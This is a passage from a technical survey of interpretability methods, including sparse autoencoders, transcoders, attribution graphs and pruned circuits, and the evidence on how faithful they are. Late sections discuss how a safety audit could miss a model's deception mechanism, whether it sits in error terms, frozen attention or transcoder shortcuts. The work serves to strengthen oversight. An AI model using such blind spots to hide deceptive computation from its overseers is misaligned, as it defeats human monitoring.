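Both dictionaries have two latents and rebuild the activations perfectly. The combined version has a lower sparsity penalty for every dog and no higher penalty for other animals, so training favours it. Its "animal" latent must be inactive on dogs, which is called feature absorption. The encoder can do this with the weights *u* − *v*, which give 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. Training a TopK autoencoder favours the combined version for a similar reason, because representing a dog with one latent allows another latent to be active.

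An "animal" latent that activates on cats, horses and whales but not on dogs will seem correctly labeled to a researcher who looks only at the texts that activate it. Someone who uses the latent to detect animals will miss every dog, and switching it off will have no effect on texts about dogs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from earlier work on language models, in which a latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

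In a related effect called feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. By choosing the dictionary's size, the researcher therefore partly determines how specific its concepts are.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe another way a feature can be divided, which they call sharding, where two latents have nearly the same decoder direction but are active in different contexts. In one autoencoder for the small language model Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "my" and "whose". Adding either decoder direction to the activations raised the model's score for the same target word by a similar amount. A list of labels would still present them as two features.

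### What changes with the random seed

If latents were simply the network's features, separate training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. The researchers then paired the latents of the two runs so that their directions were as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner by encoder and by decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

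Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. Even across nine runs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a run had no counterpart in the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent of them.

The threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the animal example, it would treat the dictionaries with and without absorption as identical, even though their "animal" latents respond differently to every dog. The unshared latents were also not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well where it would be active.

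The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Autoencoders trained with the penalty on total strength were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 using smaller dictionaries found that over 90 per cent of latents were shared.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and compared the latents by decoder direction alone. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in almost all of them or almost none. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned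 substrings more often than descriptions of stable ones (39 per cent against 11 per cent).

The unstable latents may still describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues find that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same subspace, which suggests that each run uses different axes within it, just as two people can give the same place on a map different coordinates. Some overlap is inevitable because the subspace has an effective size of about 60 per cent of all dimensions. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions in one run, which worked almost as well on another.

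### The random-weights control

Researchers often judge latents by whether people or language models can describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the same kind of check that had revealed problems with some saliency maps. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent. The same model then received passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether those were the words that activated the latent.

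In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, though they were better separated in the smallest models. A control in which each word received a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance.

A random network still gives the same word a similar vector whenever it appears, so an autoencoder can find latents for individual words, which are easy to describe. The experiment therefore shows that a good average score for descriptions is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. It doesn't show that latents from trained networks are meaningless. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few distinct tokens in every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers.

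An average over latents also gives a rarely used latent as much weight as one that dominates the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 autoencoders by giving a language model only the description of a latent and asking it to rank three passages by how strongly each activated that latent. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the quarter of latents that contributed most to total activation, and 64.1 per cent of the time for the rest. Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time. The difference was small on average, but it reached about 8 percentage points between the most and least dominant quarters in one common type of autoencoder.

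### The part that the dictionary leaves out

Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B explained about 85 per cent of the variance in the activations it was trained to rebuild, leaving 15 per cent unexplained. Because length scales with the square root of variance, the typical error is about 39 per cent as long as the typical distance of an activation vector from the average. Some of this error may be noise, but, like the principal components that people drop, it can have a large effect on the output despite its small share of the variance.

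An autoencoder can also explain most of the variance while missing most of the true features. The researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were common and many were very rare. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

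Rare features add little to the variance, which helps to explain the result. In the experiment, the most common 8 per cent of features account for more than half of all occurrences. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The method can find the right features in favourable conditions, but researchers can't tell from the variance explained whether those conditions hold. On real activations, dictionaries whose directions were kept close to random starting values scored almost as well on several standard measures as dictionaries without that constraint.

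### Features that are not single directions

Sparse autoencoders decompose activations into separate directions, but some features may need two or more dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be split into two independent features, and breeds of dog into features that never occur together, but a feature whose values lie on a circle cannot be split in either way.

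The researchers found circles by grouping latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time and plotting the results. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week formed a ring in calendar order, as did the months. An autoencoder tends to cover such a ring with many directions. It can describe each day with one active latent, whereas a pair of axes would often need two active latents. The resulting list has separate entries for Monday and Tuesday but doesn't show that they are neighbours.

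To test whether models used the circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activation for that word.

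They also reported that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the ring represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

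The gaps between days also appeared with natural text. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts that ended in a day of the week and substituted each of the other days in turn. After they removed the shift that the context caused in all seven versions, the activations formed seven distinct clusters. Days may be an unusually favourable case because there are only seven. For days of the week, though, seven separate latents describe quite well which states occur, and the circle adds how those states are arranged. Gupta and colleagues also cite later evidence that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

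### Whether the features help with a task

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether latents improve probes, leaving aside whether the latents are real. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, from a model's activations. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe built on a few of them should need less training data and be less affected by misleading examples.

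The researchers used 113 data sets and activations from Gemma 2 9B. They compared probes on latents with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours. For each data set, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this first with only the five standard methods to choose from, then with the latent probes added. This procedure avoids singling out the tasks on which latents happened to do well.

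With plenty of data, the procedure chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding latent probes didn't meaningfully improve performance when training data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, latent probes didn't beat logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

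These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders as a general tool for probing, but weaker evidence about what the network represents. Logistic regression can find a useful direction in the raw activations without a dictionary, so even a perfect dictionary might not improve on it when there are enough examples. Kantamneni and colleagues also list other tasks where latents helped, such as finding and removing bias in a classifier.

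### From finding a feature to changing an output

A latent may predict the model's output but have little influence on it, just as an input feature the model ignores can predict the output if it always equals one the model uses. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove the broader point that scores based only on activations and outputs can't, in general, determine the effect of an intervention that moves activations in a direction absent from the observed data.

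Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for example, Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing out the latent that ranked first on a statistical importance score barely changed this probability. Zeroing out the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, so that latent had been making the correct answer less likely.

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting such effects in four models. The gradient of the output correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower it in 91 to 97 per cent of cases where there was any effect. Predictions from linear probes were correct in 17 to 35 per cent of cases. The probes scored below half partly because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong, and they read only the last token, where many of the latents were never active. But the gradient estimate was badly off for most latents when the researchers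 added a latent's direction at five times its highest observed strength.

### The network's own units or one useful vocabulary

The best evidence that latents correspond to units the network uses comes from interventions. Engels and colleagues fitted their weekday circle in a plane found by grouping latents from layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Moving the starting day within that plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 on the model's log-odds scale, or odds of about seven to one. A circle fitted directly to the activations did slightly better in that layer, with a lead of 2.58. But when the researchers applied both to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the directly fitted circle had almost no effect. The autoencoder had apparently found something the model uses across layers, though its training included no information about weekdays. The stable latents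 in GPT-2 are further evidence, since they keep reappearing and carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions.

However, a successful intervention doesn't show that the dictionary divides the activations the way the network does. In the animal example, adding the combined dog direction increases both "animal" and "dog", so the model would probably write about dogs even though the dictionary is wrong about the network's units. The weekday experiment has a similar limitation. It supports the plane as a whole, but any pair of axes in that plane would have worked equally well.

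Equally well-trained autoencoders learn different latents, which is the most direct evidence that any one set of latents is one of several ways to describe the activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations and shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses. Their conclusion fits the evidence on whole dictionaries better than the view that dictionaries list the network's units. Some latents, especially stable ones whose effects researchers have tested, may still be close to units the network uses.

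This matters most when someone wants to show that a feature is absent. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and then verify, for example, that it will never lie. A "deception" latent may be inactive because the model isn't deceiving anyone, or because a more specific latent has absorbed that case. The relevant feature may also be too rare for that training run to have found, or it may lie in the part of the activations that the autoencoder didn't rebuild.

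## Replacing a network's computation with a sparse copy

A sparse autoencoder can show which features are present at one point in a network, but not how the network computes later features from them. To trace this, researchers replace parts of the network with sparse copies whose steps they can read. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, Olah (2025) argues that researchers underestimated how big a change this was. He thinks a dictionary that only describes activations may make the computation hard to follow, but won't mislead anyone as long as its features are understandable and rebuild the activations well. A copy of a computation can meet both conditions and still reach its outputs by the wrong steps. His view of dictionaries is a little generous, since an "animal" latent that misses dogs can also mislead people.

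### Transcoders

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block followed by a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read from.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP and a related feature after it. Thousands of neurons may lie between the two, and the rest of the input affects how each neuron responds. An intervention on one prompt can show that the first feature activates the second on that prompt, but not whether Polish surnames always activate the second feature or whether English surnames would too.

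Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this by training a sparse stand-in for the MLP. Their transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input *x* and its output $\hat{y}$ approximates the MLP's output instead of rebuilding *x*. Only the first term of the training loss changes:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

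Each feature adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, where the encoders of later features can read it. If a feature has strength $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, its direct contribution to a later feature with encoder direction $e_j$ is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The strength depends on the prompt, but the product in brackets is the same for every prompt. If that product is 0.5, a strength of 2 contributes 1 and a strength of 3 contributes 1.5. Researchers can therefore use the weights to find general connections between features, which they couldn't do with the original MLP.

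Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

### Circuit tracing step by step

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach to whole language models at Anthropic. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Instead of training a separate transcoder for each layer, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The copy of layer ℓ's MLP output is

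$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer ℓ′. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token.

Replacing all the language model's MLPs with these copies gives the replacement model. Attention works as before. In the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's for 50 per cent of the test prompts, even though the transcoder's average reconstruction error was only about 11.5 per cent. Small errors in one layer change the inputs to the next, so later copies receive activations unlike those they were trained on.

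How closely the copy matches the original depends heavily on the test. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model's top token was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent, so a small disturbance could easily change it. By contrast, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7 per cent of tokens for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using different transcoders and prompts from its own memory tasks. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs, and the pictures kept their composition but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that image classifiers performed almost normally when copies replaced only their late MLPs, but worse when copies replaced every MLP.

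Because the replacement model makes too many errors to explain individual answers, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt *p*, record how far each copy misses the true MLP output, and add the missing amount back as a constant:

$$\text{MLP output} = \hat{y}(x) + e_p, \qquad e_p = y_p - \hat{y}_p$$

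They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one, and the numbers the model divides activations by to keep their size stable. With these changes, every activation and output matches the original model's exactly on that prompt.

This match is not evidence that the copy is good, because the error terms guarantee it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how they "absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture". The earlier straight-line proxy for *x*², 3*x* − 1, gives 8 instead of 9 at *x* = 3. Adding a constant error term of 1 makes it exact there, but at *x* = 4 the corrected line gives 12 instead of 16. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would produce an exact match, since the error terms would then contain the whole MLP output.

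The last step is to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Each connection shows how much one node adds to another. This is calculated much as it is for a pair of transcoder features, but it also includes paths through the frozen attention. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. The reduced graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

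Error terms can account for much of the influence in these graphs. For one example prompt, about 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens when the graph was built with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37 per cent when it was built with a separate transcoder for each layer. The rest came from error terms, whose causes the graph can't explain. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

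Freezing attention leaves out another part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph connected the answer to a feature active on the correct option. It didn't show how the model determined that this option was correct, because that information had affected where the model attended.

Some newer methods also replace the attention layers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse replacements for both the MLPs and the attention layers of Leela Chess Zero. In one position, the network gave a move that would deliver immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8 per cent, and gave another move a higher one. The researchers traced this to features that overestimated a defensive threat, and checked this explanation by intervening on the features.

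### What the interventions showed

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an attribution graph explains the substitute model and applies to the original only if the substitute is faithful. Researchers can test parts of the explanation by changing a feature's contribution inside the original model. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers suppress the features for Texas and add features for California, the model answers "Sacramento". Although the features come from the transcoder, the original model produces the answer, so the result is evidence that the original uses an intermediate step about the state.

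The results for arithmetic were less clear. The graph for 36 + 59 had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, with the last digit from 6 + 6, but the answer was 91. The experiment supports a separate path for the last digit, but not a precise rule for what the model does when part of that path is missing.

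Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature in the original model. The researchers also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in size.

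The graphs are useful for suggesting mechanisms, but a long chain of steps needs more checking than a single connection. The case studies tested the graphs in ways that made them easier to confirm. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effects, and tried several layers before using the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention frozen during the interventions.

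### A transcoder that memorises what the network did not

A transcoder can compute a different function from its target even in a single layer. Olah demonstrated this with a network that returns the absolute value of each input number, using two ReLU neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Most of the numbers in the inputs were zero, and the rest were spread evenly between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network found nearly the right features. Olah then repeated one input *p*, whose first three numbers were 1 and whose others were 0, until it made up 5 per cent of the data. A new transcoder trained on this data learned a feature that detected *p* as a whole and produced the whole output for it. The network had no such feature, since it treats each number separately and had not been retrained.

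The penalty on active features rewards memorisation, because the network's own method needs three active features for *p*, one for each 1, while the memorised version needs only one. Olah found that memorised features appeared when the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty was large enough.

We can build a simplified version by hand. Consider only inputs with three numbers, none of them negative. Let the transcoder have a feature for the repeated input,

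$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

which adds its strength to all three outputs. Give it three more features, one for each output, that subtract the other two inputs, such as ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₃). These stay inactive on the repeated input.

| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output | Active features in the transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
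| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

This transcoder would have no error if the data contained only the repeated input and inputs with a single non-zero number. But it fails completely on (1, 1, 0), which the network handles in the same way as every other input.

A researcher who examined only the transcoder would conclude that the network had memorised *p*. The equivalent mistake with a language model would be to conclude that it had memorised a passage that was merely common in the transcoder's training text. Language models do memorise some passages, so the transcoder feature alone isn't enough to tell whether the model memorised this one.

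Transcoders can go wrong in fewer ways than a proxy that matches only the final output, because each one must reproduce the MLP's output after a single nonlinear step. This is like requiring a sorting program to match another program's memory after every swap. The absolute-value example shows that this restriction doesn't guarantee a faithful copy, even of one layer.

### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

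Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At *p*, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. In the hand-made transcoder, every output depends equally on all three inputs:

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

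If the first input drops from 1 to 0.9, the network therefore outputs (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss. The squared difference here is 6, 1 for each wrong entry, even though the outputs at *p* are identical.

Computing the full table for a large MLP would take a great deal of computation. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the right penalty on average and adds little computation. In his toy example, this removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly distorted.

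A transcoder can reduce the new penalty in an unintended way by learning barely active features with large weights. These features change the slopes a lot but add little to a penalty on total activation strength. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features makes this harder.

A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that it also uses for other features, activating that feature produces one large effect in the Jacobian and about nine small ones. The small ones are side effects of sharing neurons, and Olah doesn't want the transcoder to copy them. Nobody has a general rule for how much of the mismatch to ignore.

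Real transcoders often match the slopes poorly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model. Nearly all of this similarity came from transcoder features that closely matched individual MLP neurons. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

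Some of that contrast follows from the definition, since the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons. But the neuron-like features also reappeared more reliably in new training runs. Of roughly 32,000 features in one transcoder, 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those resembled neurons. Increasing the size to about a million features raised the number of matches to only 22,000.

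Transcoders found some specific concepts that neurons missed. For about three quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature was active on the phrase in the text that activated it most strongly, while almost no neurons were. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents such features. Their results weaken the case for treating every transcoder feature as a step in the MLP's computation, though the Jacobian comparison covered only small changes to the inputs.

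Olah separates this problem of mechanistic faithfulness from simplicity. A transcoder might describe a ring of weekdays with seven features. If those features predict the layer's behaviour correctly, the description may be needlessly long, but a researcher can still learn something true from it. An unfaithful transcoder's description can be short and easy to read but wrong about how the layer works, so Olah considers unfaithfulness the more serious problem.

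### How a cross-layer transcoder skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong because their features can write directly to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues value this because it shortens graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features that activated one another, while the cross-layer version had all its Copenhagen features in the first layer. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which the shorter one left out. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found interesting structure with cross-layer transcoders, and hints that sparse proxies may break down mechanisms differently.

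*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests this in a network whose mechanism is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), with each input equal to 1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

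If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1, and if *c* and *d* differ, either *g* or *h* is 1. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

The output *i* is 1 only if both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, using eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each responded to one of the input combinations for which *i* is 1 and wrote that answer directly to the second layer. The other four corrected the outputs for inputs in which a pair was equal. Separate transcoders for each layer also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second layer read *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, as the network does.

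We can see how the shortcut works by writing *i* as a sum of four features that read the inputs directly:

$$\begin{aligned} i ={}& \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ &+ \mathrm{ReLU}(-a+b+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a+b-c+d-3) \end{aligned}$$

This is simpler than the trained transcoder but skips the same step.

| Test | Network's *i* | One-step copy's *i* |
|---|---|---|
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
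| Same input, with *e* set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input (2, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The intervention in the middle row exposes the difference because the network depends on *e* and the copy doesn't use it. The two versions give the same outputs for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions, so comparing outputs reveals the difference only outside that range. Within it, their slopes from the inputs to *i* are also the same, so comparing those slopes wouldn't reveal the skipped step either.

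The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. When the answer is true, the network's own method needs two active features in the first layer and one in the second, whereas a single transcoder feature can write the outputs of both layers. In Anthropic's design, the penalty for a feature is

$$\lambda \tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert\, a\bigr)$$

where *a* is the feature's strength, *c* is a constant and $W_{\text{dec}}$ joins its decoder directions for all layers into one long vector. Joining *N* directions of length 1 gives a vector of length √*N*. Writing to 16 layers therefore makes the length 4, while 16 separate features would have a total length of 16. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, writing to more layers adds almost nothing to its penalty.

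Nobody knows the true steps in real language models in enough detail to repeat this test, so the researchers looked for signs that cross-layer transcoders move too much work into early layers. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders trained together on the same data had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, almost all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in the other graphs they accumulated steadily with depth.

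In a case study, Gemma-2-2B correctly continued a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". Separate transcoders contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active in 11 of 20 newly written prompts with such lists and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model couldn't have memorised. The cross-layer graph, in which the researchers found no equivalent features, suggested that the model simply looked up a memorised phrase.

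The interventions show that the verb features affect the model, but not how much the model relies on them for this licence, and the cross-layer account could be closer to the truth. Different teams also made the two kinds of transcoder, so some of the difference may come from training. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide other preliminary evidence from two cross-layer transcoders, in which the features that wrote more to other layers were less similar to the model's neurons (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93).

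Researchers who commented on the work raised several objections:

- One wanted to see inputs on which the toy network and its cross-layer copy gave different outputs, because he cared about faithfulness only when it affects predictions about new inputs. The researchers replied that two different circuits can agree on new inputs too. The one-step formula supports both points, since it agrees over a wide range but fails beyond it.
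- Another asked whether the skipped step matters when one layer is enough to compute the function. It does if someone wants to know how this particular network works, or what will happen if they change *e*. For predicting its answers to the 16 inputs, it doesn't.
- The same commenter thought that the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The pattern across layers makes a general bias more plausible, but a single case can't establish how often it hides an important step.
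- Someone who had trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 had already tried penalising each layer's decoder separately and saw little change in how features were spread across layers. The length calculation may therefore be only part of the explanation.

### Circuits cut from sparse networks

Another approach is to make the model itself sparse instead of training a separate copy. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights were non-zero. They then removed most of the nodes while preserving performance on a narrow task, which left a small circuit made from the model's own parts. A later replication mostly confirmed that sparse models give smaller circuits than ordinary ones, but also found that the circuits could work differently from the models they came from.

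In one task, a circuit of about ten nodes did well at choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence containing a name. The replication then replaced the correct answers with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 per cent accurate, although nobody had trained the model to give these answers. Choosing which nodes to remove can therefore create a behaviour that the full model lacks.

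In another task, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The pruning data always used one male and one female name, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun a probability of 81 per cent, which requires something like matching the first name. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero in these cases.

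Individual nodes also changed roles. One node was active on male names in the full model but on female names in a pruned circuit, with the opposite sign. A label based on the node's behavior in the circuit would therefore be wrong for the full model, even though the node and its weights came from that model.

These results come from small models and simple tasks, and they concern the pruning method more than sparse weights in general. Attribution graphs may be less vulnerable because researchers don't choose their nodes by directly maximising task performance, but this hasn't been tested. A small, readable circuit that performs well is still weak evidence about the full model, because the search selects for small size and good performance without checking that the nodes keep the roles they have in the full model.

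### When the proxy has no deception circuit

Barez and colleagues apply this problem to safety testing. They argue that if researchers search a proxy for "deception circuits" and find none, the target model may still have them, because the proxy and the target can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. The researchers can conclude only that they didn't find the mechanism in the proxy.

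Circuit tracing could miss a deceptive mechanism in several ways. The mechanism could be in the error terms, which affect the output but aren't explained by the graph. It could depend on how the model computes its attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and doesn't explain. Or the transcoder could replace several steps with a shortcut, as it did for the two XORs, and lose the intermediate feature that would have revealed the deception. A close match between the copy and the original model on ordinary prompts doesn't rule out any of these. Nor does the match on the studied prompt, because it is exact whatever the transcoder has learned.

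Researchers who find a suspicious circuit in the proxy can test it by changing its features in the original model. If they find none, they have no feature to change, so to justify a claim of absence they would need a limit on how much the original model's computation can differ from the proxy's. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for a mathematical bound on this difference based on reconstruction error, and training proxies to respond to interventions as the original models do. The bound would need further assumptions, because the transcoder in the XOR example had no reconstruction error on any of the 16 inputs and still left out the second step.

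## Testing whether a proxy matches the model

A transcoder can match every output of a network and still skip one of its steps, as happened with the two XORs. Researchers therefore need more than one kind of test. Here are the main ones, ordered by how much they can establish:

| Test | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | The proxy predicts the model's outputs for inputs like those used to fit it |
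| New kinds of input | The predictions also hold for the new kinds that someone has tried |
| Interventions | The model responds to internal changes as the proxy's steps would lead one to expect |
| Controls | The method would not have given an equally good result where there was nothing to find |

Controls come last because the value of every other result depends on them.

### Familiar inputs

The easiest test is to draw new inputs from the same source as those used to fit the proxy, then compare the proxy's outputs with the target model's. If the two agree on all of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on less than 0.3 per cent of inputs from that source. This bound does not apply to inputs from other sources.

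Proxies for language models rarely agree that well, so researchers often report how much of the model's performance survives when the proxy replaces part of it. Barez and colleagues list a common measure, loss recovery:

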